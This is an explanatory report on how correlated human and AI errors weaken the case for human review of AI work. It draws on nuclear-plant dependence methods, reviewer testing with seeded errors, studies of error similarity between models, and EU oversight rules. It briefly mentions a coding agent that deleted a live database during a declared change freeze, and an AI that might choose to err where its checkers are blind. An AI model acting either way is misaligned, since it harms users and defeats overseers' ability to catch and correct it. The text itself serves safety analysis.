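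An organisation that has counted m and w doesn't need the scale, because m/w is the miss rate. The levels are most useful before any data exist, to show how much the safety argument depends on an untested assumption.

### What the two actions share

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) simplified method, SPAR-H, keeps THERP's five levels of dependence but adds a psychological account of it. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain that two failures are linked when operators misunderstand the situation and carry that misunderstanding from one action to the next. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem is more likely to fail at the next action until new information corrects the diagnosis, whereas one who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is not. Changing the crew may not be enough, because a whole organisation can share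 a mistaken belief.

Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with a real loss of coolant at a shut-down reactor. They considered what would have happened if the operators had not believed their falling level readings. The pumps would eventually have begun to fail and set off alarms, forcing the operators to reconsider. They therefore set the dependence of the next action at zero. Someone reviewing an AI's work could get the same effect by phoning the garage that issued an invoice, but not by rereading the AI's summary of the invoice.

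SPAR-H also sets minimum levels of dependence for a chain of checkers: none for the first checker, moderate for the second and high for any after that. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, found that analysts were applying this rule too widely. They limited it to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder to catch and correct an error, and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example when the two are colleagues who trust each other and don't use a form. Analysts may go below the minimum if they record a compelling reason.

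Suppose a reviewer misses 50 of the AI's 200 errors, and a manager then signs off the drafts. If the manager would miss 10% of errors working alone, and the manager's misses are moderately dependent on the reviewer's, about 11 errors get through. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their unaided miss rates would predict two errors.

Whaley and colleagues also suggest that analysts should not normally put the probability of a single human failure below one in 100,000, because causes that nobody modelled start to matter at that level. For example, a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour. Other NRC guidance recommends the same floor for several human failures combined, mainly to make analysts consider dependence. Analysts can go lower if they have good grounds for assuming little or no dependence. If four reviewers each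 miss 1% of errors independently, all four will miss the same error once in 100 million, and a safety argument that used this figure would need very good grounds for assuming independence.

THERP assumes by default that small steps within a task are dependent, so analysts have to justify treating them as independent. Analysts using SPAR-H, which deals with larger events, have to justify dependence instead. THERP's default seems safer for AI review, because the reviewer judges the same item as the AI, often from the same material and sometimes with the AI's answer in view.

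In the NRC's newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), analysts check whether the two actions share a function or system, personnel, a location or a procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. If none of these applies, the actions are independent. Dependence is complete if a fault in a shared procedure probably caused the first failure and nobody has a chance to recover from it before the second action.

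In all other cases, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action and gives each change a probability. For example, a first failure that gives the crew a biased picture of the situation has a value of 0.05, and one that gives them a wrong picture has a value of 0.3. Analysts can discount a change if they have a reason, such as separate cues that would correct the wrong picture. If they don't know enough to choose a value, they use the highest. The values combine as

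probability of second failure = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

With *k* = 0.1 and a wrong picture of the situation (0.3), the result is 37%. If the first failure also hides important cues (0.2), the result rises to about 50%. This is THERP's formula with *a* set to 30% in the first case and 44% in the second, but here the analyst has to name the reasons for the dependence.

The questions transfer to AI review better than the numbers, which come from a model of nuclear operators. Kichline and colleagues also tell analysts to leave out any condition that would have existed without the first failure. One such condition is a tumour that is faint for both the software and the radiologist. In mammography, shared difficulty of this kind caused most of the dependence, so anyone adapting the method would need a separate k for hard cases.

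In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) object that preset levels of dependence often leave its cause unexplained, and they model the shared cause directly. If an operator fails while following a procedure, their model raises the probability that the procedure is confusing, which raises the estimated failure rate of every other action that uses it. An organisation could treat a document shared by an AI and its reviewer in the same way, but it would need data on how often the document is wrong.

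### Testing reviewers on the AI's own errors

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends first defining which errors people must detect, by when, and with what information. In the drafting example, suppose these errors are wrong figures and false statements of fact.

The organisation can then measure three miss rates. The first is the unaided miss rate. Some reviewers work on cases from the source documents without seeing the AI's drafts, and the organisation records how often they make or overlook the error in question, both in general and on the cases that the AI got wrong. For the second, it plants (seeds) errors in correct drafts, puts those drafts in the normal queue, and counts how many of the errors reviewers miss. The third is the share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss in that queue. To find these errors, investigators have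 to check a random sample of drafts, including approved ones, against sources that neither the AI nor the reviewers used.

The table shows invented results, with different reviewers for the last two columns.

| Class of error | Seeded errors missed | AI's errors missed, draft hidden | AI's errors missed, draft visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
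| False statements | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Both classes | 8 of 80 (10%) | 11 of 60 (18%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

A test using only seeded errors would give a miss rate of 10%, but reviewers miss 25% of the AI's own errors, so the coincident-failure ratio is 2.5. About half of the increase remains when the draft is hidden, which suggests shared difficulty or misconceptions. The rest appears when reviewers can see the draft. Almost all of the increase comes from false statements. For wrong figures, the difference between 5% and 7% could easily be chance.

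Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio for each class of error, with confidence intervals, and remeasuring it whenever the model, its supplier or its fine-tuning changes. Suppose an update removes 25 of the 30 wrong figures but none of the false statements. Reviewers who perform as before would now miss about 38% of the remaining errors instead of 25%. Such a change may not show up in overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

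The tests should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every draft misses no errors. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of skill called d′ (d-prime), which combines the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and objects to 5% of correct drafts has a d′ of about 2.9. If she objected to only 1% of correct drafts with the same d′, she would catch only about 73% of errors. An organisation that measures her miss rate and then asks her to raise fewer objections can no longer rely on that measurement.

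Conditions during the test should match ordinary work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure, and it checked more when told that errors were more common. People might also check more if an examiner planted an error in every fifth draft. Reviewers should also have their usual deadlines and workload, and should not know which drafts are part of the test.

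Agreement between people and AI is a poor substitute for these tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI–human process for evaluating tenders that had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, below a limit of 5% at 95% confidence. That result supports a claim about consistency, but it doesn't show how many errors people caught, because an error made by both the person and the AI would count as agreement.

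### How many errors a test needs

A reviewer who catches every error in a short test may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claiming with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p requires an n large enough to make this chance 5% or less. The table also shows how many errors the test needs if the reviewer misses one or two.

| Miss rate to be ruled out | Errors needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
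|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 25% or more | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are numbers of errors, and errors are rare. If the AI errs on 2% of drafts, investigators would have to check about 1,450 drafts to find 29 errors and about 15,000 to find 299. Seeding errors takes less work, but at one planted error per 100 drafts, reviewers still have to review 2,900 drafts to be tested on 29. The numbers apply to each class of error separately, and 29 copies of the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

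Good reviewers can also fail the test. Someone who truly misses 5% of errors has a 23% chance of catching all 29, so an organisation should choose the size of the test in advance and allow for a few misses, rather than keep testing until it gets a perfect run.

Measuring false alarms also requires many correct drafts. In their example, Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases would estimate d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, and that using 400 correct cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

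### Seeded errors, real errors and unknown errors

Seeding many errors doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Examiners can plant only errors they recognise. If everyone in the office believes a myth about tax law, nobody will think of planting it. A planted error may also contradict the rest of the document, such as a changed total that no longer matches the figures above it. But an AI that misreads a figure at the start may carry the mistake through every later calculation, leaving no inconsistency for the reviewer to notice.

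*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose those defects. Testing reviewers only with planted bugs that crash the program would not reveal this weakness.

Reusing the AI's past errors makes the planted ones more realistic, and examiners can change every related figure to keep the document consistent. Gan and Gan caution that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that were planted. Ghanem adds that examiners should rotate the test cases and keep them confidential, since an adversary who learned them could optimise against them.

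Tests on the AI's real errors have a different gap, because investigators can score only the errors they recognise. If the AI, the reviewer and the investigators all share a mistake, the draft is counted as correct. Suppose the AI makes 200 errors, the investigators recognise 160 of them, and reviewers miss 40 of those 160, for a measured miss rate of 25%. If reviewers also miss the 40 errors that the investigators don't recognise, their true miss rate is 80 of 200, or 40%. A larger sample would make the 25% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

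Later events can reveal some of these errors, as interval cancers do in breast screening. Until then, the organisation has to explicitly allow for them. If u is the share of the AI's errors that nobody recognises, and m is the reviewers' miss rate on the rest, the total miss rate is u + (1 − u) × m. The value of u is a judgement, and writing it down lets others challenge it.

### Wording a limited claim

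A miss rate applies only to work that somebody reviews. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Even if those people never missed anything, they would examine only one flagged record in 2,000. Automated filtering selects the 50, so they may be among the most worrying, but a safety argument would need evidence of that before claiming that human review catches a larger share of the flagged problems. A company could test the monitors and human review together, including on records that no person sees, by seeding flaws before the monitors run and counting how many get past both.

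The credit should also expire, because reviewers' skills change while they work with the AI. Gan and Gan point to the rules for American reactor operators, who keep their active status only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

The model paragraph below uses the invented results from the table, in which reviewers missed 15 of the AI's 60 errors. At 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 36%. Assuming that 10% of the AI's errors are recognised by nobody raises this limit to 42%, which the company rounds up to 50%. If the AI errs on 2% of drafts, the claimed escape rate is 1%, five times the 0.2% expected if human and AI errors were independent.

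> The company claims that human review stops at least half of the AI's errors. Investigators checked a random sample of 3,000 reviewed drafts against sources that neither the AI nor the reviewers had used, and found 60 errors. Reviewers had missed 15 of them while working at their normal pace, without knowing which drafts the investigators would check. The claim allows for sampling error and assumes that neither the reviewers nor the investigators recognised a further 10% of the AI's errors, an estimate based on judgement rather than measurement. It also assumes that a person reviews every draft and can open the source documents, and that wrong figures remain about half of all errors. The company claims no separate credit for catching false statements, because reviewers missed 13 of 30 and the true miss rate could be as high as 60%. The claim excludes errors that the AI or anyone else introduces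 deliberately. It lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the company changes the AI model, its instructions, the type of work or the review procedure. The company will then repeat the test before claiming further credit.

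## What correlation does to the case for keeping people in charge

The company in the model paragraph claims an escape rate of 1%, whereas multiplying the two failure rates would have given 0.2%. Whether that difference matters depends on the argument the figure supports.

### The premise that correlation attacks

The defence-in-depth case for keeping a person in charge usually runs as follows, here with the figures from the drafting example:

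1. The AI makes too many errors for anyone to use its work unchecked (2% of drafts).
2. A person checks every draft and misses few errors (10%).
3. The person is no more likely to miss an error the AI made than any other error.
4. So few errors get past both (0.2%).
5. That is few enough for this kind of work.
6. So the organisation can safely use the AI as long as a person stays in charge.

Correlation undermines premise 3, and premise 4 doesn't follow without it. Suppose the work can tolerate an escape rate of 0.3%. If the coincident-failure ratio is 2.5, the escape rate is 0.5% and the argument fails, even though the reviewer catches three quarters of the AI's errors and is well worth employing.

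AI developers use a larger version of the same argument. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, and ask which conditions would defeat several safety techniques at once. In their exploratory analysis, four of seven techniques, including RLHF, are at risk if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Human review has much the same weakness. RLHF and human review therefore both fail on tasks where people can't tell good answers from bad ones, because people's ratings won't train the errors away and their review won't catch them.

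### One decision, counted twice

When a person decides with an AI's help, they make one decision, with one error rate. Suppose a hospital's AI suggests the wrong diagnosis for 2% of patients, and doctors who use it make the wrong final diagnosis for 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000. The doctors' error rate is this low partly because the AI is usually right. If someone treats "the AI is usually right" and "the doctor would notice" as two separate layers of safety and multiplies 2% by 1.5%, they get 0.03%, or 3 wrong diagnoses in 10,000, because they have counted the AI's accuracy twice.

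To find out what the doctors add as a check, the hospital has to split the 150 errors into AI errors the doctors accepted and correct suggestions they overruled. Perhaps they accepted 110 of the AI's 200 errors and overruled 40 correct suggestions. In that case they miss 55% of the AI's errors, which the hospital couldn't work out from the two headline rates alone.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI can mislead in the same way. Suppose the AI is right on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time.

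| How the doctor decides | They agree | The agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with independent errors | 74% | 97% |
| After seeing the AI's answer, accepting 95% of right ones and 60% of wrong ones | 91.5% | 93% |
| By always accepting the AI's answer | 100% | 90% |

The patient's file looks the same in all three rows, with an AI result and a doctor's signature beneath it. Someone who treats the result and the signature as independent opinions will expect about 3% of agreed answers to be wrong, but the true figure could be 7% or 10%.

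An organisation can avoid double counting in two ways. It can measure the final error rate of the person and the AI together, as the Swedish screening trial did, and claim no separate credit for the person. Or it can multiply the AI's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate on those errors, as long as it also counts the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

### An AI that catches people's slips

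Radpour draws a more hopeful conclusion from the idea of layers. A benchmark study of laboratory safety judged current models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this assumes the AI works alone. Researchers miss hazards because they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to a risk that has never hurt them, and a language model has none of these problems. Even a mediocre AI could therefore catch some of the hazards they miss. In Radpour's example, a tired researcher on a night shift spots half of the hazards and the AI spots 70%, so together they miss only 15%.

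The argument depends on the researcher's and the model's errors being weakly correlated, which Radpour asserts but does not measure. Errors caused by fatigue fit this assumption, because the researcher's tiredness does not affect what the model misses. Other causes of error count against it. For example, if few textbooks describe a hazard, both the researcher and the model may never have learned about it.

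For a rested researcher who spots 80% of hazards, Radpour's multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 6%. The two studies of unaided people in the previous section implied a degree of dependence of a little over 40%. At 40%, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 16%. The AI would then reduce the researcher's misses from 20% to 16%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 14. Both studies used unusually hard cases, so the real gain could well be between 4 and 14 points.

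The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. Readers in the British mammography trial did not, and the software barely reduced their miss rate. Radpour acknowledges that people may ignore the AI or become complacent, but the joint figures do not account for either. If the tired researcher stops looking and waits for warnings, they will together miss the 30% of hazards that the AI misses. That is fewer than the tired researcher would miss alone, but more than a rested researcher would miss without AI.

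Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That reduction is a good reason to give doctors the AI, but the 12% is the error rate of doctors and AI together, so we can't tell from it how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught.

In Radpour's arrangement, a person does the whole task and the AI looks for what they missed. Many designs that keep people in charge instead have the AI do the task and a person look for its mistakes, so evidence that an AI catches people's mistakes does not show that people catch the AI's.

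### Is a person more independent than a second model?

Ghanem defends human review by arguing that reviewers need only be more independent of the AI than whatever would replace them, not fully independent. The obvious replacement is a second AI model, and the comparison of people and models on safety tasks supports Ghanem's argument, because two models shared more errors with each other than either did with people.

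Models may also be growing more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

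A value of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

In the same study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a larger model from another company. The larger model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% compared with 41%.

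*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's wrong answer and appear to confirm it, though the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models fail together. Some wrong options may mislead models and human reviewers alike.

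### Coding agents repeat an old experiment

Two 2026 preprints tested whether programs written by different AI systems fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 27 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

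That ratio of 3.7 understates how alike most of the faulty programs were. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with its failures account for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Within each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, when chance would have produced 24 or fewer.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

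Ron and colleagues then had every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But the one very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so voting did much less to reduce failures from the mistake that many of them shared.

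*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. No pair of models did better than the best single model.

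Programs that failed in different ways sometimes shared the same basic error. In a problem about whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining its layout.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which seems to contradict Goel and colleagues. The results may differ because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones. A strong model avoids many simple mistakes that weak ones share. The difference between code and multiple-choice questions may also matter. Neither study covers the strongest models now in use, so it is unclear whether their errors are converging.

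A person's errors are therefore probably less correlated with an AI's than a second model's errors are. That helps an organisation choose between them, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which requires the person's failures to be independent of the AI's. A second model can also read all of the AI's output, while people have time for only a small part.

### What each kind of checker covers

Some checkers did not learn from human text. Deterministic tools, such as a program that flags unsafe use of computer memory, apply fixed rules. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input. The table draws on Ghanem's comparison of these alternatives.

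| Checker | What it can check | What it shares with the AI | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Almost anything, including whether the requirement makes sense | Hard cases, misconceptions, source documents, and the AI's answer if the reviewer sees it | Errors that people overlook or have no time to find |
| Second AI model | Almost any text or code, in bulk | Much of the training text, and often the tools and instructions | Mistakes common to many models, and wrong requirements |
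| Deterministic tools | Particular kinds of fault, such as memory errors and crashes | Little, unless the AI wrote the rules or tests | Every other kind of fault, such as giving the wrong person access |
| Formal proof | Whether a program meets its specification | The specification | A wrong specification, or wrong assumptions about the hardware |

Suppose a company wants managers to see only their own staff's pay, but the specification just says that managers can see pay records. An AI writes code that lets every manager see everyone's pay. A second model compares the code with the specification and approves it. A deterministic tool finds no memory errors, and a proof confirms that the code meets the specification. A programmer who checked the code against the specification would approve it too. A payroll clerk who tried the system would probably spot the problem in minutes, because she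 knows what the company wanted.

A person may add little where a good automatic check exists. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 American government contest in which automated systems, working without human help, found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and acceptably repaired 68% of those they found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

An organisation that adds such tools should then measure its human reviewers again, because the tools may remove the errors that people caught most easily.

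### Reasons for human control that don't depend on catching errors

Ghanem concludes that a safety process needs independent checks, and that people are only one possible source of them. People remain necessary for three other tasks. They decide what the system is for, because no checker can tell whether its own specification is right. They answer for the results, because current rules hold people and organisations responsible rather than software. And they can stop the system from outside when one fault or attacker may have defeated every check inside it.

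None of these tasks requires a person to approve each action. Under Ghanem's proposal, an accountable person sets limits in advance and the AI acts freely within them. Security software could block a suspicious internet address on its own if the block expires automatically. A change to login code would wait for a person, who would judge it before seeing the AI's recommendation. The most important criterion is whether someone can undo the action. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A stored copy limited the harm by making the data recoverable.

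Ghanem also hypothesizes that auditing a sample of limited actions will catch more errors than asking people to approve a large volume one by one. An auditor who examines a random 10% of actions and catches 90% of the errors there finds 9% of all errors. A bored reviewer who checks every action but catches only one error in five finds 20%. The audit does better only if the reviewer catches fewer than 9% of errors, the sample targets the riskiest actions, or each discovery leads to a repair that prevents similar errors.

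Correlation can also affect the power to stop a system. Someone with full authority to switch the AI off may see no reason to if all their information comes from the AI's own reports. Ghanem allows for an independent automatic monitor that triggers the halt, with a person responsible for setting its thresholds. If a system chooses to err in cases its checkers are likely to miss, the average correlation measured on ordinary errors no longer gives an upper limit on the risk.

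Some reasons for human control hold however correlated human and AI errors are. Suppose a study found that an insurer's reviewers catch none of the AI's errors. The insurer would have to withdraw any claim that review lowers the escape rate and stop any use of the AI that depended on that claim. But customers would still have good reason to want a person who can hear an appeal and overturn a decision. The insurer would also still need someone to decide which mistakes are tolerable and someone who could shut the system down. These reasons don't reduce the escape rate and can't fill a gap in a numerical safety argument.

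They also require more than a person's signature. Ghanem says that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time to judge an action should not count as providing oversight. For example, a caseworker who signs 400 decisions a day can't meaningfully answer for any of them.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, whatever their measured error rates. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the companies providing these systems have the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They discuss how hard this duty will be to enforce, and propose that technical standards refer to current research on the bias. Organisations that use the systems also have duties, including providing competent human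 oversight, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

Awareness of automation bias alone protects overseers only weakly, as the experiments with warnings showed, and it does nothing about hard cases, shared misconceptions or faulty documents. A provider could therefore make overseers fully aware of the bias, and they could still miss most of the AI's errors.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry.
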